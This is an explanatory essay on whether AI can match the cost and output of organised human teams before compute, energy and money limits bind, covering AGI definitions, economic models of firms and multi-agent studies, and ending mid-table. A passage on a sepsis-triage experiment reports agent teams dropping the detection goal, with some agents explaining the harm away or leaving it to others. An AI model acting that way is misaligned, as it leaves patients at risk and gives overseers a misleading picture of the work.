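# Can artificial general intelligence outperform organised human teams on cost and performance before resource limits bind?

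## The question and the argument behind it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system able to do nearly all the work people do. But people do much of this work in organisations, where workers with different skills divide a job, share information and follow managers toward a common goal. A system that outscores a typical employee on a test may still be unable to replace that employee's team, or may cost more to run than the team's wages. AI also depends on limited supplies of chips, electricity, data and money. The question is whether AI can do the work of organised human teams as well and as cheaply as they do, before shortages of those inputs stop or slow its growth.

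Suppose a team of ten spends a year building and shipping accounting software for small firms. The team has four programmers, two testers, a designer, a technical writer, a product manager who finds out what customers want, and a head of engineering. Each person works 2,000 hours, for a total of 20,000, and costs $200,000 in pay and overheads, for a total of $2 million. AI reaches parity with this team when it delivers a product at least as good for no more than $2 million, including the cost of failed attempts and the wages of anyone who checks the result. The cost ratio is the AI's bill divided by the team's, so it would be 0.5 if the AI's bill were $1 million and 3 if it were $6 million.

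### Why using AI costs money each time

Most of the systems discussed here are large language models, which produce text, computer code and instructions for other software. A developer first trains the model, using computers to adjust billions of internal numbers (parameters) until the output is good enough. Training a leading model occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, but the developer pays for it only once per model. Running the finished model is called inference, and it costs money on every use. The model reads and writes in tokens, fragments of text that average about three quarters of an English word, and generating each new token requires another round of calculations with the parameters. Copying a model to another machine costs almost nothing, but running the copy uses chips and electricity for as long as it works.

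An agent is a model working in a loop. The model receives a task and proposes a step, such as opening a file or running a test. Ordinary software carries out the step and adds the result to a record, which the model reads before proposing the next step. Long tasks therefore use many tokens. An agent that takes 200 steps and rereads 50,000 tokens at each one processes ten million tokens, which costs $30 at an illustrative price of $3 per million. Providers often discount text that the model has just read, but agents also write out long reasoning, try several approaches and start again after mistakes, so a finished task can cost many times as much as a single clean attempt.

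By mid-August 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was using more than $600 of computing a day on agents, according to Fortune (2026), which took the figure from OpenAI's post *Research acceleration* (2026). At $600 a day, that is $150,000 over 250 working days, on top of the researcher's pay. An AI developer has unusual reasons to spend so heavily, but if the ten-person software team did the same, its annual cost would rise from $2 million to $3.5 million, and it would need to produce 75% more to break even.

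### Definitions of AGI and the human baseline

OpenAI's 2018 charter gives the best-known definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Microsoft's AI chief, Suleyman (2025), uses a stricter one in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, taking up the common view of AGI as the point at which AI can "match human performance at all tasks". Google's definition, which Fletcher and Khan (2026) present alongside the other two in *Pathways to AGI*, covers only "most cognitive tasks" and so excludes manual labour. None of the three includes cost. AI that outperformed the software team for $50 million a year would count toward all of them, even though no firm would buy it.

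Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, bases his economic Turing test on the labour market. In Alan Turing's original 1950 test, a machine had to pass for a person in conversation. In Mann's version, as Fletcher and Khan describe it, an agent does a job and the employer hires it without knowing that it is an AI. The threshold is half of all jobs, weighted by pay, so a post paying $200,000 counts four times as much as one paying $50,000. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson had proposed a similar "employment test" in 2005, one of many definitions discussed in *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024). Mann's test is closer to parity than the companies' definitions because an employer who hires at the going wage also accepts a price. But it assesses agents one job at a time. An agent might be hired for each of the ten jobs on the software team, yet ten such agents might ship nothing if they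 duplicate work or lose track of what the others decided.

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, under which Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology were to lapse once AGI arrived, came to include a more directly financial test of AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the clause changed. A 2023 agreement set the threshold at systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would decide whether AGI had been reached, and by Willison's reading they dropped the clause in April 2026. Profit would have been a poor measure of parity with human teams, since a company could earn $100 billion from tools that speed up those teams without replacing them.

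All of these definitions compare AI with "humans", and the result depends on which humans are meant. Fletcher and Khan note that the comparison could be with the best person at each task, a random person, an average person or many people together. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, also identifies hidden choices about which tasks count and under what conditions of access and effort people attempt them.

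An average person is a low bar for the software team. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses "AGI" to mean roughly median human performance on most cognitive tasks. The median person cannot program, so a system could meet that definition and still be no use as one of the four programmers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, lists a far more demanding definition, by which AI must match the top professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. Such a system could do any desk job on the team, but it might not be able to do all ten at once well enough to deliver a product.

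Genewein and colleagues use organisations as the benchmark only for artificial superintelligence (ASI). Their ASI must reliably outperform groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology. A ten-person software team falls in the wide gap between their definitions of AGI and ASI, so AGI as they define it could arrive without the team losing their jobs. They fix the year because better tools make people more capable, which would otherwise keep raising the standard. The standard is rising for the software team too, because its members can now use AI agents. A firm considering replacing the team would compare AI alone with the team using agents, which is harder to beat than the team without them.

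Choices like these shift dates by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues explain that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. Parity lies between capability and deployment. It requires AI to be competitive on price as well as capable, but firms may take years to adopt AI after it becomes the better buy.

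Few tests come near the scale of a team. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, measure AI against a well-educated individual and state that the result does not directly predict automation. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI agents, finds that most benchmarks of AI research skill report no human score, or only a score after 8 or 40 hours of work. Forty hours is one five-hundredth of the time the software team works in a year. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), also from Google DeepMind, reports a similar lack of robust human comparisons in tests of general cognition. Judging whether AI matches teams therefore requires extrapolating from short tasks that people did alone, or relying on evidence from actual firms.

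### Impossible, late, expensive or scarce

People often conflate four doubts about AI replacing workforces: AGI is impossible; it is possible but far off; it will be capable but too expensive; or it will be cheap per task but too scarce to replace a workforce.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that AGI is impossible. Computers run mathematical models, they argue, and human intelligence arises from a complex system that mathematics can only partly model. Because past patterns in such a system do not guarantee its future behaviour, they conclude that training on more data does not close the gap. They say this is "not a claim about computational speed or hardware". If they are right, unlimited chips would bring AGI no nearer, and there is no reason to ask whether it could outperform human teams before resource limits bind. They do grant that language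 models are very effective in software engineering when people review the output carefully. AI could therefore take over many of a software team's hours without being general, and whether that saves money would depend on the cost of the review.

The other three claims do bear on the question, because each concerns time, price or quantity. If AGI arrives late, then in 2030, for example, no budget would buy an agent that could take a product from customer interviews to release. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) think AGI is likely eventually but estimate only a 0.4% chance that AI will do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043.

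They also distinguish capability from affordability more sharply than most. Their term "transformative AGI" excludes both a superhuman system that costs too much and a cheap one with uneven abilities. They set human cost at $25 an hour. At that rate the software team's 20,000 hours would cost $500,000, a quarter of its actual budget. AI at $60 an hour of equivalent work would be cheaper than the programmers but too expensive for most of the world's jobs, so whether AI is too expensive depends on which workers it is compared with. Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, makes a related complaint that the best-known charts of AI progress show the length of task agents can finish but not what the work costs. If the cost of finishing a task grows faster than the length of the task, AI becomes less competitive with people even as it becomes more capable.

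Measuring the cost of a single task does not reveal scarcity. Suppose agents could do the software team's year of work for $200,000, but the world had only enough chips to run 50,000 such projects at once. The first buyers would pay that price, but further buyers would bid it up until some of them went back to hiring people. A cost ratio measured on a handful of tasks can therefore be far below the ratio that would hold if every firm tried to switch. A resource limit binds when a shortage of some input, rather than a lack of customers or ideas, determines how much AI work gets done.

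### The sceptical argument

Put together, the sceptics' case has four premises. It is a reconstruction from several authors, and some of them would reject the conclusion.

1. Organisations do more than their members can do singly.
2. AI does not yet match organisations on whole jobs.
3. Closing that gap costs as much as human labour or more.
4. The chips, electricity, data and money needed to close it run short first.

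The conclusion is that AI will not reach parity with organised teams before resource limits bind.

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), written at Google DeepMind, supports the premise about organisations. In its economic model, teams of people with complementary skills can outperform AI that is more capable than the average person. Shane Legg, the third author, also co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*, which supplies much of the optimists' case. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders support the premises about cost and shortage. They treat the number of chips AGI would need as the biggest unknown. If it needed about 100,000 silicon wafers, the discs from which manufacturers cut chips, production would be easy, but if it needed a billion, the investment would be nearly impossible. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) adds that people's time for checking agents' work is also scarce.

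The premises about organisation and whole jobs concern performance. A sceptic who establishes both, and also that AI's costs are high, has shown only that AI has not reached parity yet. Models are improving and prices are falling, so the gap might close in a few years. The sceptic therefore needs the premise about shortages to show that AI will not reach parity before resource limits bind. This premise also depends most on timing, because a shortage that arrived a year after parity would limit how many teams AI replaces, but the sceptic's argument would still fail.

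Optimists deny each premise:

- **On organisations:** copies of one AI can share what they have learned, memories included, without the losses that occur when people explain things to one another, so AI could gain more from working in numbers than people do.
- **On whole jobs:** the length of task that agents can finish has grown exponentially for years, and if that continues it will reach the scale of a team's project.
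- **On cost:** the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work falls at least fourfold a year, by an estimate that Genewein and colleagues call conservative, so a run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years.
- **On shortages:** better chips, more investment and better algorithms together raise "effective compute", the supply of computing adjusted for how efficiently AI uses it, about tenfold a year.

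The numbers behind the last two replies need some care. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year by multiplying yearly gains of 1.5 from hardware, 2.5 from investment and 3 from algorithms, which gives 11.25, and rounding down. Sceptics expect investment, among other things, to run short. If it stopped growing, effective compute would still grow 4.5 times a year, or about 90 times in three years. On these figures, a shortage of money alone would not stop progress, unless algorithms also improve more slowly when researchers have fewer chips to experiment on.

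The fourfold fall in cost applies to a fixed workload, meaning work that AI can already do. That may not include everything the software team does in a year. Genewein and colleagues concede that more advanced models might need much more computing, and that useful work might require those models. If the computing needed for a team's work grows fourfold a year while its unit cost falls fourfold, the total cost stays the same.

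## What an organisation adds to its members' abilities

Sceptics begin by claiming that an organisation can do more than its members can do separately. In the ten-person software team, the technical writer could not build the product alone, and the programmers might build one that customers cannot follow. But the ten also spend hours in meetings and on messages, and customers do not pay for those hours. Imas and colleagues assign numbers to both effects in an invented economy of fourteen people, then add AI and work out which firms survive. They chose the numbers for illustration and present the results as scenarios, not forecasts. The model is useful because it separates two kinds of progress in AI, and people's jobs depend on which comes first.

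### Complementary skills

The economy makes a product that needs both coding and writing. Six coders have a skill of 9 in coding and 1 in writing, six writers have the reverse, and two coordinators have 1 in each. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its members' average coding skill (a) and average writing skill (b), or 2/(1/a + 1/b), which is low whenever either average is low. A coder working alone scores 2/(1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8, and so does a writer. A coder and a writer together average 5 in each skill, so the pair scores 5, nearly three times what either scores alone, even though their individual skills haven't changed.

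Imas and colleagues call this "mosaic intelligence". Individual tests cannot detect it, and the fourteen people average only 1.69 when scored separately. AI may be able to supply some of the skills an individual lacks. In a 2025 field experiment that Imas and colleagues cite, individuals working with AI matched the output quality of two-person human teams.

### Why firms stop growing

Each worker also has a coordination score, which is 0.75 for coders and writers and 0.97 for coordinators. In a firm of m workers whose average coordination is c, output per worker is

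competence × e^(1.75m/(1+m)) × (1+m)^c ÷ (1+m).

The exponential term represents the gains from dividing up the work, which come quickly at first and then level off. The term (1+m)^c represents what each worker gains by building on colleagues' work, and the division by 1+m represents attention spread over more and more colleagues. As long as c is below 1, the loss of attention eventually wins. Output per worker peaks at a best size of

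m* = 1.75/(1 − c) − 1,

which is six when c is 0.75.

Three coders and three writers therefore make an ideal firm, in which each person produces 13.8 units. Merging two such firms would increase the gains from dividing work by 12%, but the strain on attention would reduce output by 14%. The merged firm of twelve would produce 158.9 units, compared with 165.3 from the two separate firms.

Adding a coordinator to a firm of six lowers the firm's competence from 5 to 4.4, because the coordinator is poor at both tasks. Output still rises from 82.7 to 91.0, because everyone works together better. The coordinator would produce only about 2.3 units alone. A firm that hired on individual test scores would reject coordinators first, even though each adds more than three times as much to a team as they would produce alone.

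In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) asked why one big firm does not carry out all production. He argued that firms exist because using the market has costs, such as finding out prices and negotiating a contract for each exchange. Employing someone replaces many of those contracts with one. A firm expands until organising another transaction internally costs as much as using the open market or leaving it to another firm. Coase argued that expansion gets harder because organising costs rise, managers put more resources to the wrong uses, and labour or other inputs may cost a large firm more.

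The coordination score stands in for Coase's first two reasons. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that powerful AI could weaken the second reason by recording knowledge that only local staff used to have and helping the centre process it. AI that made contracts cheap to negotiate could also make firms smaller, but the model cannot show that effect because it omits the cost of using the market, the other half of Coase's comparison.

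Fred Brooks, who managed the OS/360 project at IBM, explained in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) why software teams run into the same difficulty. Every new worker has to learn the technology, the goals and the plan, so the training effort grows in proportion to the number of workers. If each worker's part of the job must also be coordinated separately with every other part, that effort grows as n(n − 1)/2, where n is the number of workers. The ten-person software team has 45 pairs of members, and a team of twenty would have 190. This is the basis of *Brooks's Law*, which holds that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later". Brooks himself called the law an "outrageous oversimplification", according to the encyclopedia entry *Brooks's law*.

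AI would change the effort of joining a project and the effort of communicating within it in different ways. A new copy of a model arrives with everything the original learned in training, and Imas and colleagues point out that copies can pass one another entire codebases and working records. That should make joining a project easier. But twenty copies form as many pairs as twenty people, so easier communication helps only if the copies can also make good use of what they receive. Experiments on groups of agents are needed to test whether they can.

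### When AI is better than the average person

Imas and colleagues define "minimal AGI" as AI that at least matches the average lone person in competence and coordination, but does not beat the best people at every task and has coordination below 1. The weakest AI that qualifies has a skill of 1.69 in both coding and writing, and coordination of 0.78. Its competence remains 1.69 however many copies work together, because averaging identical workers changes nothing. The best firm made up of these copies has about seven of them and produces 4.9 units per copy, compared with 13.8 for the human specialists.

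An AI with a skill of 3 in both tasks would outscore each of the fourteen people tested individually, but the human team would still produce more per worker. This supports the sceptics' premise. It also counts against the view that AGI threatens whole teams, if "AGI" means roughly median human ability, as it does for Genewein and colleagues.

The advantage is limited, though, because a good enough generalist can match a team of specialists without being an expert in either task. By the model's formula, AI with coordination of 0.78 matches the specialists' output per worker once its skill in each task reaches about 4.7, little more than half of a coder's skill in coding or a writer's in writing.

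To reach parity, AI must match the team's cost as well as its output, and the model's prices heavily favour people. Each AI copy costs 1, while a person will work for as little as 0.25. At that wage, a team of six specialists makes each unit for 0.018, and a firm of seven AI copies would need a skill of about 19, twice the best human's, to undercut it. If people would not work for less than 1, a skill of 4.7 would be enough. The prices matter here at least as much as the benefits of teamwork.

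Raising AI's competence from 1.69 to 12 increases output per copy from 4.9 to 35.2, but the best AI firm still has seven copies, because competence does not appear in the formula for the best size, m*. Better coordination increases the best size, to 34 copies at a coordination level of 0.95 and 174 at 0.99. Above 1 there is no best size, since every added copy makes the others more productive.

Below the threshold of 1, coordination matters more than skill for firm size, but not for output. With skills held at 1.69, perfecting coordination can raise output per copy only to 9.7, about double. The model assumes that competence multiplies output in the same proportion at every firm size, so better skills cannot enlarge a firm whose mix of workers stays the same. In a real software team, skill probably improves coordination too, because a programmer who makes fewer mistakes leaves less for colleagues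 to find and discuss.

### Diverse groups and identical copies

Copies of one model share its weaknesses as well as its strengths. *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (Hong and Page, 2004) suggests that this could hold a group back even if every member is excellent. Hong and Page simulated searchers on a circle of 2,000 points, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each searcher had a fixed rule, such as looking 1, 4 and then 11 steps ahead, and moved whenever it found a higher value. When one got stuck, the next took over from the same point, so a group stopped only where all its members were stuck.

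Groups of ten searchers chosen at random reached an average value of 94.53, compared with 92.56 for groups of the ten best individual searchers. The best searchers tended to have similar rules and got stuck in similar places. Hong and Page also proved that, in very large pools of candidates, the top performers become so alike that together they do no better than the single best one. A group of identical AI copies would start out that alike, apart from any variety due to chance or different instructions.

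Critics have attacked both the proof and the simulation. The mathematician Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, calls the arguments "fundamentally flawed". Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, accept the proof but regard it as a weak claim about what can happen in very large groups. They also repeated the simulation and found that nearly half of the random groups had all twelve possible step lengths between them, so those groups were simply trying everything. Because the values were random, there was also no pattern for an expert to exploit. When they added a rising sequence of values that the right steps could follow, the high-ability groups generally won. Random groups had a slight advantage only when groups were large and following the sequence required many different steps.

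Findings on other tasks are also mixed. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* summarises earlier research in which diversity mattered more than ability for estimating quantities, while ability tended to matter more for hard technical problems. *The more the merrier?* finds that large groups may not be preferable for complex problems whose correct answers are hard to demonstrate.

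Complementary skills are a stronger argument for organisations than Hong and Page's result that a random group can beat a group of experts. They also do not depend on that result. Hong and Page's searchers all do the same job in different ways, whereas the members of a software team do different jobs, all of which are necessary to build the product.

### Four kinds of AI and the jobs that remain

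To see what happens to employment, Imas and colleagues give their economy two markets. In the deep market, the fourteen people can sell everything they make at a price of 0.3. In the niche market, the price buyers will pay falls to zero once output reaches 200 units. They then compare four regimes, which differ in AI's skills and coordination. The table shows their worked example for each regime, with a minimum human wage of 0.25.

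| Regime | AI skill in each task | AI coordination | Best AI firm | Specialist wage | Coordinator wage | People with jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | – | 4.15 | 2.41 | All 14 |
| Minimal AGI | 1.69 | 0.78 | 7 copies | 2.90 | 1.30 | All 14 |
| Supercompetent | 12 | 0.78 | 7 copies | 0.39 | 0.48 | All 14 |
| Supercooperative | 1.69 | 1.60 | No limit | 0.41 | 0.25 | 12 specialists, about 1 coordinator |
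| Superintelligent | 12 | 1.05 | No limit | 0.27 | 0.25 | 12 specialists |

Under minimal AGI, firms add AI copies until the price of the product falls to the cost of making it with AI, about 0.20. Human teams are still more productive per worker, so everyone keeps a job, but their output sells for less and they earn less.

Supercompetent AI is better than every person at both coding and writing, but its coordination is no higher than 1. The specialists move to the niche market, where two human teams of six supply 165 of the 181 units sold. The coordinators are still very bad at coding and writing, but they join AI firms, where they help very productive copies of the AI work together, and for the first time they earn more than the specialists.

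Supercooperative AI has coordination above 1 without beating the best people at every task. That coordination lets one giant AI firm undercut all smaller ones in a large enough market, so it takes over the deep market. The niche market is too small for this advantage to develop fully, so human teams survive there. Some coordinators lose their jobs because AI no longer needs their help.

Superintelligent AI has both advantages. It supplies the deep market through one giant firm and leaves the coordinators with nothing to do. All twelve specialists keep their jobs in the niche market, but their pay falls by 94%, to just above 0.25, the level at which they would rather stop working. A further fall of about 7% in the price of their output would bring their pay down to that level. Imas and colleagues limit the scenario to AI near the threshold of superintelligence and do not consider what happens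 as it improves further.

### Gradual and sudden displacement

Jobs can disappear from firms that survive, or because firms close. To show the difference, the authors raise the minimum human wage to 1, the same as the cost of a copy.

In one example, AI's coordination stays at 0.96 while its skill in both tasks rises from 3 to 3.4. A single firm employing both people and AI serves the niche market. The firm starts with 4.6 specialists (the model allows fractions), has 2.4 when AI's skill reaches 3.15, and has none at about 3.3. Replacement looks smooth here partly because the example starts after the human-only firms in the niche market have gone.

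The other example holds AI's skills at 4 and raises its coordination from 0.80. All twelve specialists have jobs until coordination reaches about 0.852, when an AI-only firm becomes cheaper than a human team and specialist employment falls to zero. Between coordination of 0.84 and 0.86, output per copy rises by only 5%, from 13.4 to 14.1, but that is enough to pass the human team's 13.8.

Which pattern occurs depends on whether people and AI work better together or apart. If they have different strengths and coordinate equally well, mixed firms do best and reduce their human staff gradually. If they have the same skills but people coordinate much better, adding AI to a human team weakens that advantage, so people and AI work in separate firms and human jobs can vanish all at once. In the first case, the software team could shrink as agents took over testing and then documentation. In the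 second, all ten members could lose their jobs without any earlier fall in headcount, because a rival with no human staff sold equally good accounting software for less. The drop would probably be less abrupt in practice, because real firms differ in their costs and in how they compete, while the model assumes that all human teams are the same in both respects.

### Collective superintelligence

The giant AI firm resembles what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a collective superintelligence in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He described it as a large number of smaller intellects whose combined performance, across many general fields, far exceeds that of any existing system. Companies do not meet this definition, but *Are corporations superintelligent* argues that they come closest. A company can design every part of a smartphone, which no individual could do, because the work splits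 into pieces that people can handle. But no company could write an operating system in a minute, however many people it hired. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* lists how far groups can exceed individuals as a subject for further research, so the size of the effect is uncertain even for people.

Genewein and colleagues see groups of AGI agents as one possible route to superintelligence, whether the agents trade with one another or follow a central plan. Given enough computing power, a group's ability might grow with the number of agents and how much they interact. In the model of Imas and colleagues, unlimited growth of this kind requires a coordination value above 1, and early experiments found values well below that for groups of agents.

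A firm could cross the threshold, and so count as supercooperative, but run out of chips long before its size gave it much of an advantage. Once the gains from dividing work have levelled off, output per copy grows as (1+m)^(c−1). To double its output per copy, a firm would have to become about three times as large with coordination of 1.60, as in the supercooperative example, and about a million times as large with 1.05, as in the superintelligent example.

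### How much depends on the assumptions

Imas and colleagues admit that their formula for output is a little "ad hoc", although their general results need weaker assumptions. Much of the pair's advantage in the example comes from using the harmonic mean. With an ordinary average, a lone coder would score (9 + 1)/2 = 5, the same as a coder and a writer together, so complementary skills would add nothing. With a geometric mean, the lone coder would score 3, and the pair's score would be two thirds higher.

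The formula could also understate the value of a team, because it gives everyone the same spread of work. Imas and colleagues also have a version where workers choose how to divide their time. If the coder only codes and the writer only writes, the pair produces four times as much per person as a coder who does both jobs alone. How much a team adds therefore depends on how far strength in one task can make up for weakness in another. In accounting software, a clear manual does not make up for wrong tax calculations, so something like the harmonic mean seems reasonable.

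The assumption of a single type of AI is harder to defend. Suppose that one model had the coders' skills and another had the writers'. Each would score 1.8 alone, barely above minimal AGI. Together they would score 5, and with coordination of 0.78 they would produce 14.7 units per copy, more than the human specialists' 13.8. AI could then benefit from complementary skills too. *Exploring Cooperation & Alignment* (Bullard, 2025) describes a framework for grouping AI systems with varied skills so that they can do tasks none could do alone. Different models might coordinate less well than identical copies, which start with the same internal representations. In this example, the mixed AI team would lose its advantage in output per worker if its coordination fell to 0.75, the human specialists' level.

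The model also lets firms rent any number of copies at a fixed price of 1. If chips were scarce enough to fix the number of copies, firms would bid up the rent. A copy of the weakest minimal AGI produces 4.9 units. At the deep market's original price of 0.3, those units are worth almost 1.5, so the rent could rise by nearly half. The product's price would stay at 0.3, and human teams would keep the income that unlimited copying would have taken from them. Coase's third limit on growth, the rising price of inputs, would apply to AI firms too. Imas and colleagues list capacity constraints among the practical obstacles to a giant AI firm, along with regulation, competition between AI providers and rigid supply contracts.

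Their version with divided time shows how the price of computing affects the point at which people drop out. With one type of human worker, and some technical conditions, nobody has a job once

(best ratio of human to AI productivity on any task) + (human coordination − AI coordination) × ln(1 + size of the best AI-only firm)

is no greater than the minimum human wage divided by the cost of a copy. In the authors' example, AI is twice as productive as people at every task, so the first term is 0.5. Human coordination is 0.95, the minimum wage is 0.6 and a copy costs 1. When AI's coordination is 0.80, the left side comes to 0.64, which exceeds 0.6, and people keep their jobs. At 0.90 it comes to 0.58, and they lose them. If a copy cost 2 instead, the right side would be 0.3, and people would still have jobs when AI coordinated as well as they did, despite being half as productive at every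 task.

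## Whether copies of an AI can work as an organisation

Human organisations get harder to run as they grow, and Imas and colleagues list three reasons that may not apply to AI. People have limited attention and memory. Much of what they know is hard to put into words, so a colleague who takes over a job gets only an incomplete summary. They may also advance their careers in ways that are bad for the firm.

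Copies of one model have no careers, and they can hand over their full working records where a person would write a two-page note. A firm can also start a hundred copies in minutes and switch them off when the job is done.

But sharing everything becomes impractical in a large group. If each agent writes 100,000 tokens a day and reads everything the others write, ten agents would read nine million tokens a day in total, which costs $27 at $3 per million. A hundred agents would read 990 million, for about $3,000. Ten thousand would read ten trillion, for $30 million, and each would have to read a billion tokens a day, far more than a model can consider at once. Very large groups of copies therefore have to summarise and select, as people do.

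### Early failures and newer tests

In 2025 experiments reported in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues examined groups of agents working on benchmark tasks. The groups failed on 41–87% of the tasks, according to Imas and colleagues. The failures fell into three classes: poor system design, agents working at cross purposes, and weak checking. The failure rate alone does not show that teamwork caused the failures, because a lone agent might have failed at many of the same tasks.

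Kim and colleagues tested the effect of teamwork more directly in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, using 260 controlled configurations. On planning tasks where each step depends on the one before, adding agents lowered performance by 39–70%. A second agent can do little of this work in parallel, and information can be lost at every handover. Groups without coordination also amplified early errors up to 17.2 times.

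The models in both studies are now well out of date, and developers have since built teamwork into their products. In GPT-5.6, a 2026 model, one agent can split up a task, delegate the parts and combine the results. OpenAI promises faster and more intelligent work on complex, divisible tasks in its *Builder's guide to GPT-5.6*. According to AlgeriaTech, a mode that runs four agents by default raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, from 88.8% to 91.9%, cutting failures by more than a quarter. But the mode also uses tokens less efficiently, so some of the gain may come from extra computing rather than teamwork.

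*Why one AI is better than four* (Azhar and Warren, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic tested how well agents pool what they know. Four agents had to reach a joint decision. The evidence they all held pointed to the wrong option, and only one or a few of them had the facts that pointed to the right one. With most model families, the groups chose the right option between 17% and 36% of the time, even after discussion. A single agent with all the evidence almost never chose wrongly. So agents that could share everything they knew often failed to do so, or failed to trust those that were better informed. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was the exception, with groups choosing correctly about 85% of the time, and Azhar and Warren don't know why.

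### The return on extra agents

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, quotes a post in which Ord estimates how much an extra agent adds. A swarm of four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to reach the same performance. Each therefore used about half as many tokens as the single agent, and because the four worked in parallel, they could in theory finish in about half the time.

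More generally, Ord estimates that N agents are worth as much as one agent that works N^λ times as long. Economists call λ the "stepping on toes" parameter, because it is low when people get in each other's way. The swarm of four implies a λ of 0.5, since 4^0.5 = 2. Overall, Ord estimates that ten times as many agents are worth 3 to 5 times as much work by one agent, which puts λ between about 0.5 and 0.7.

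Imas and colleagues summarise the gain from adding agents as roughly half the gain from extending one agent's reasoning. The half applies on a logarithmic scale, so with λ at 0.5, a hundred agents are worth one agent working ten times as long, not fifty times. λ plays much the same role as the coordination score in their model, where a firm can grow without limit only if the score is above 1.

With a value of 0.5, adding agents finishes the work sooner but raises the total cost. Suppose one agent could do the ten-person software team's work in a year for $500,000. Four agents would finish in six months for $1 million, and sixteen would finish in three months for $2 million, the human team's whole budget. A firm that cared only about price would use one agent. Ord had hoped for a lower value because he thinks swarms this effective could make AI more likely to rapidly improve itself.

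Some work cannot go faster however many agents join in. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that progress depends on the ability to divide work and combine the results, as well as on the amount of effort. If the software team's customers need three months to try a prototype before anyone can plan the next version, sixteen thousand agents will have to wait as long as sixteen.

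### Problems that no agent owns

Agents that share a goal can still each rely on the others to meet it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared a single coding agent with a team of one project manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model from Anthropic. The task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

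The agents could not meet both goals. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Treating just 27 of those 28 and discharging everyone else would already cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The researchers wanted to see which goal the agents would give up.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the team's program had a detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the lone agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for two weaker models. The gap tended to widen with capability on this task, but not on a second one, in which the agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation. There, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. An employer could not have predicted how a team would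 behave from how its members behaved alone.

The manager had divided the sepsis program into eight parts and given one to each coder. Teams were less likely than lone agents to run the whole program on real data, and so less likely to notice that it was missing patients. When they did notice, they were less likely to fix it. Some agents explained the problem away or left it to someone else. Across all five models, the lone agent's detection rate was 24 points higher than the team's. The difference fell to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant after allowing for whether any agent had tested the whole program, found the harm and tried to fix it. These behaviours explained less of the gap on the recommender task.

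Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility and have studied it in bystanders who fail to help in an emergency. It weakens the argument that agents will coordinate well because they have no careers to protect. A coding agent with nothing to gain from ignoring a fault in another agent's part may still ignore it, because its developer trained it to keep to its instructions.

Srinivasan and colleagues tried several obvious remedies, but a group chat, reviews by other agents, and reviews focused explicitly on safety did not work reliably. Two remedies familiar from human firms worked better. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the detection rate by 26 points over the ordinary team. When the manager also wrote a safety specification for everyone, the gain was 32 points, which put the team ahead of the lone agent.

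The sepsis teams made a worse choice between two goals, which is different from doing worse work overall, since a program that treats fewer patients also saves money. Shen and colleagues, who ran earlier versions of these tasks, draw a similar distinction in the title of their 2026 paper, *AI organizations are more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. But a buyer would care about both the quality of the work and the choice of goals. If every part of the accounting software worked but the tax total was still wrong because no agent had checked it, the AI team would not have matched the human one.

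### Agents that answer to different people

Sales and engineering departments often want different things from the same budget. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied AI agents in a similar position, each serving a different user when all the users depended on a scarce resource. It ran up to five models through 77 scenarios in four settings and compared each team of agents with a "coordinator", a single agent that received every user's request.

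In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers wanted jobs run overnight on a shared allowance of tokens. In one scenario they requested 288 million tokens from an allowance of 100 million, so the agents had to work out which jobs mattered most. In another setting, four programmers each wanted a bug fix added to a product before a deadline, and there was not enough time to test them all. In a third, agents at a fully booked clinic had to find appointments for urgent patients by moving routine ones. The table shows average scores for the two Claude models, as a percentage of the best possible result.

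| Setting | Model | Coordinator | Team | Team with a remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | Opus 5 | 64 | 30 | Beat the coordinator with 4 or 8 users |
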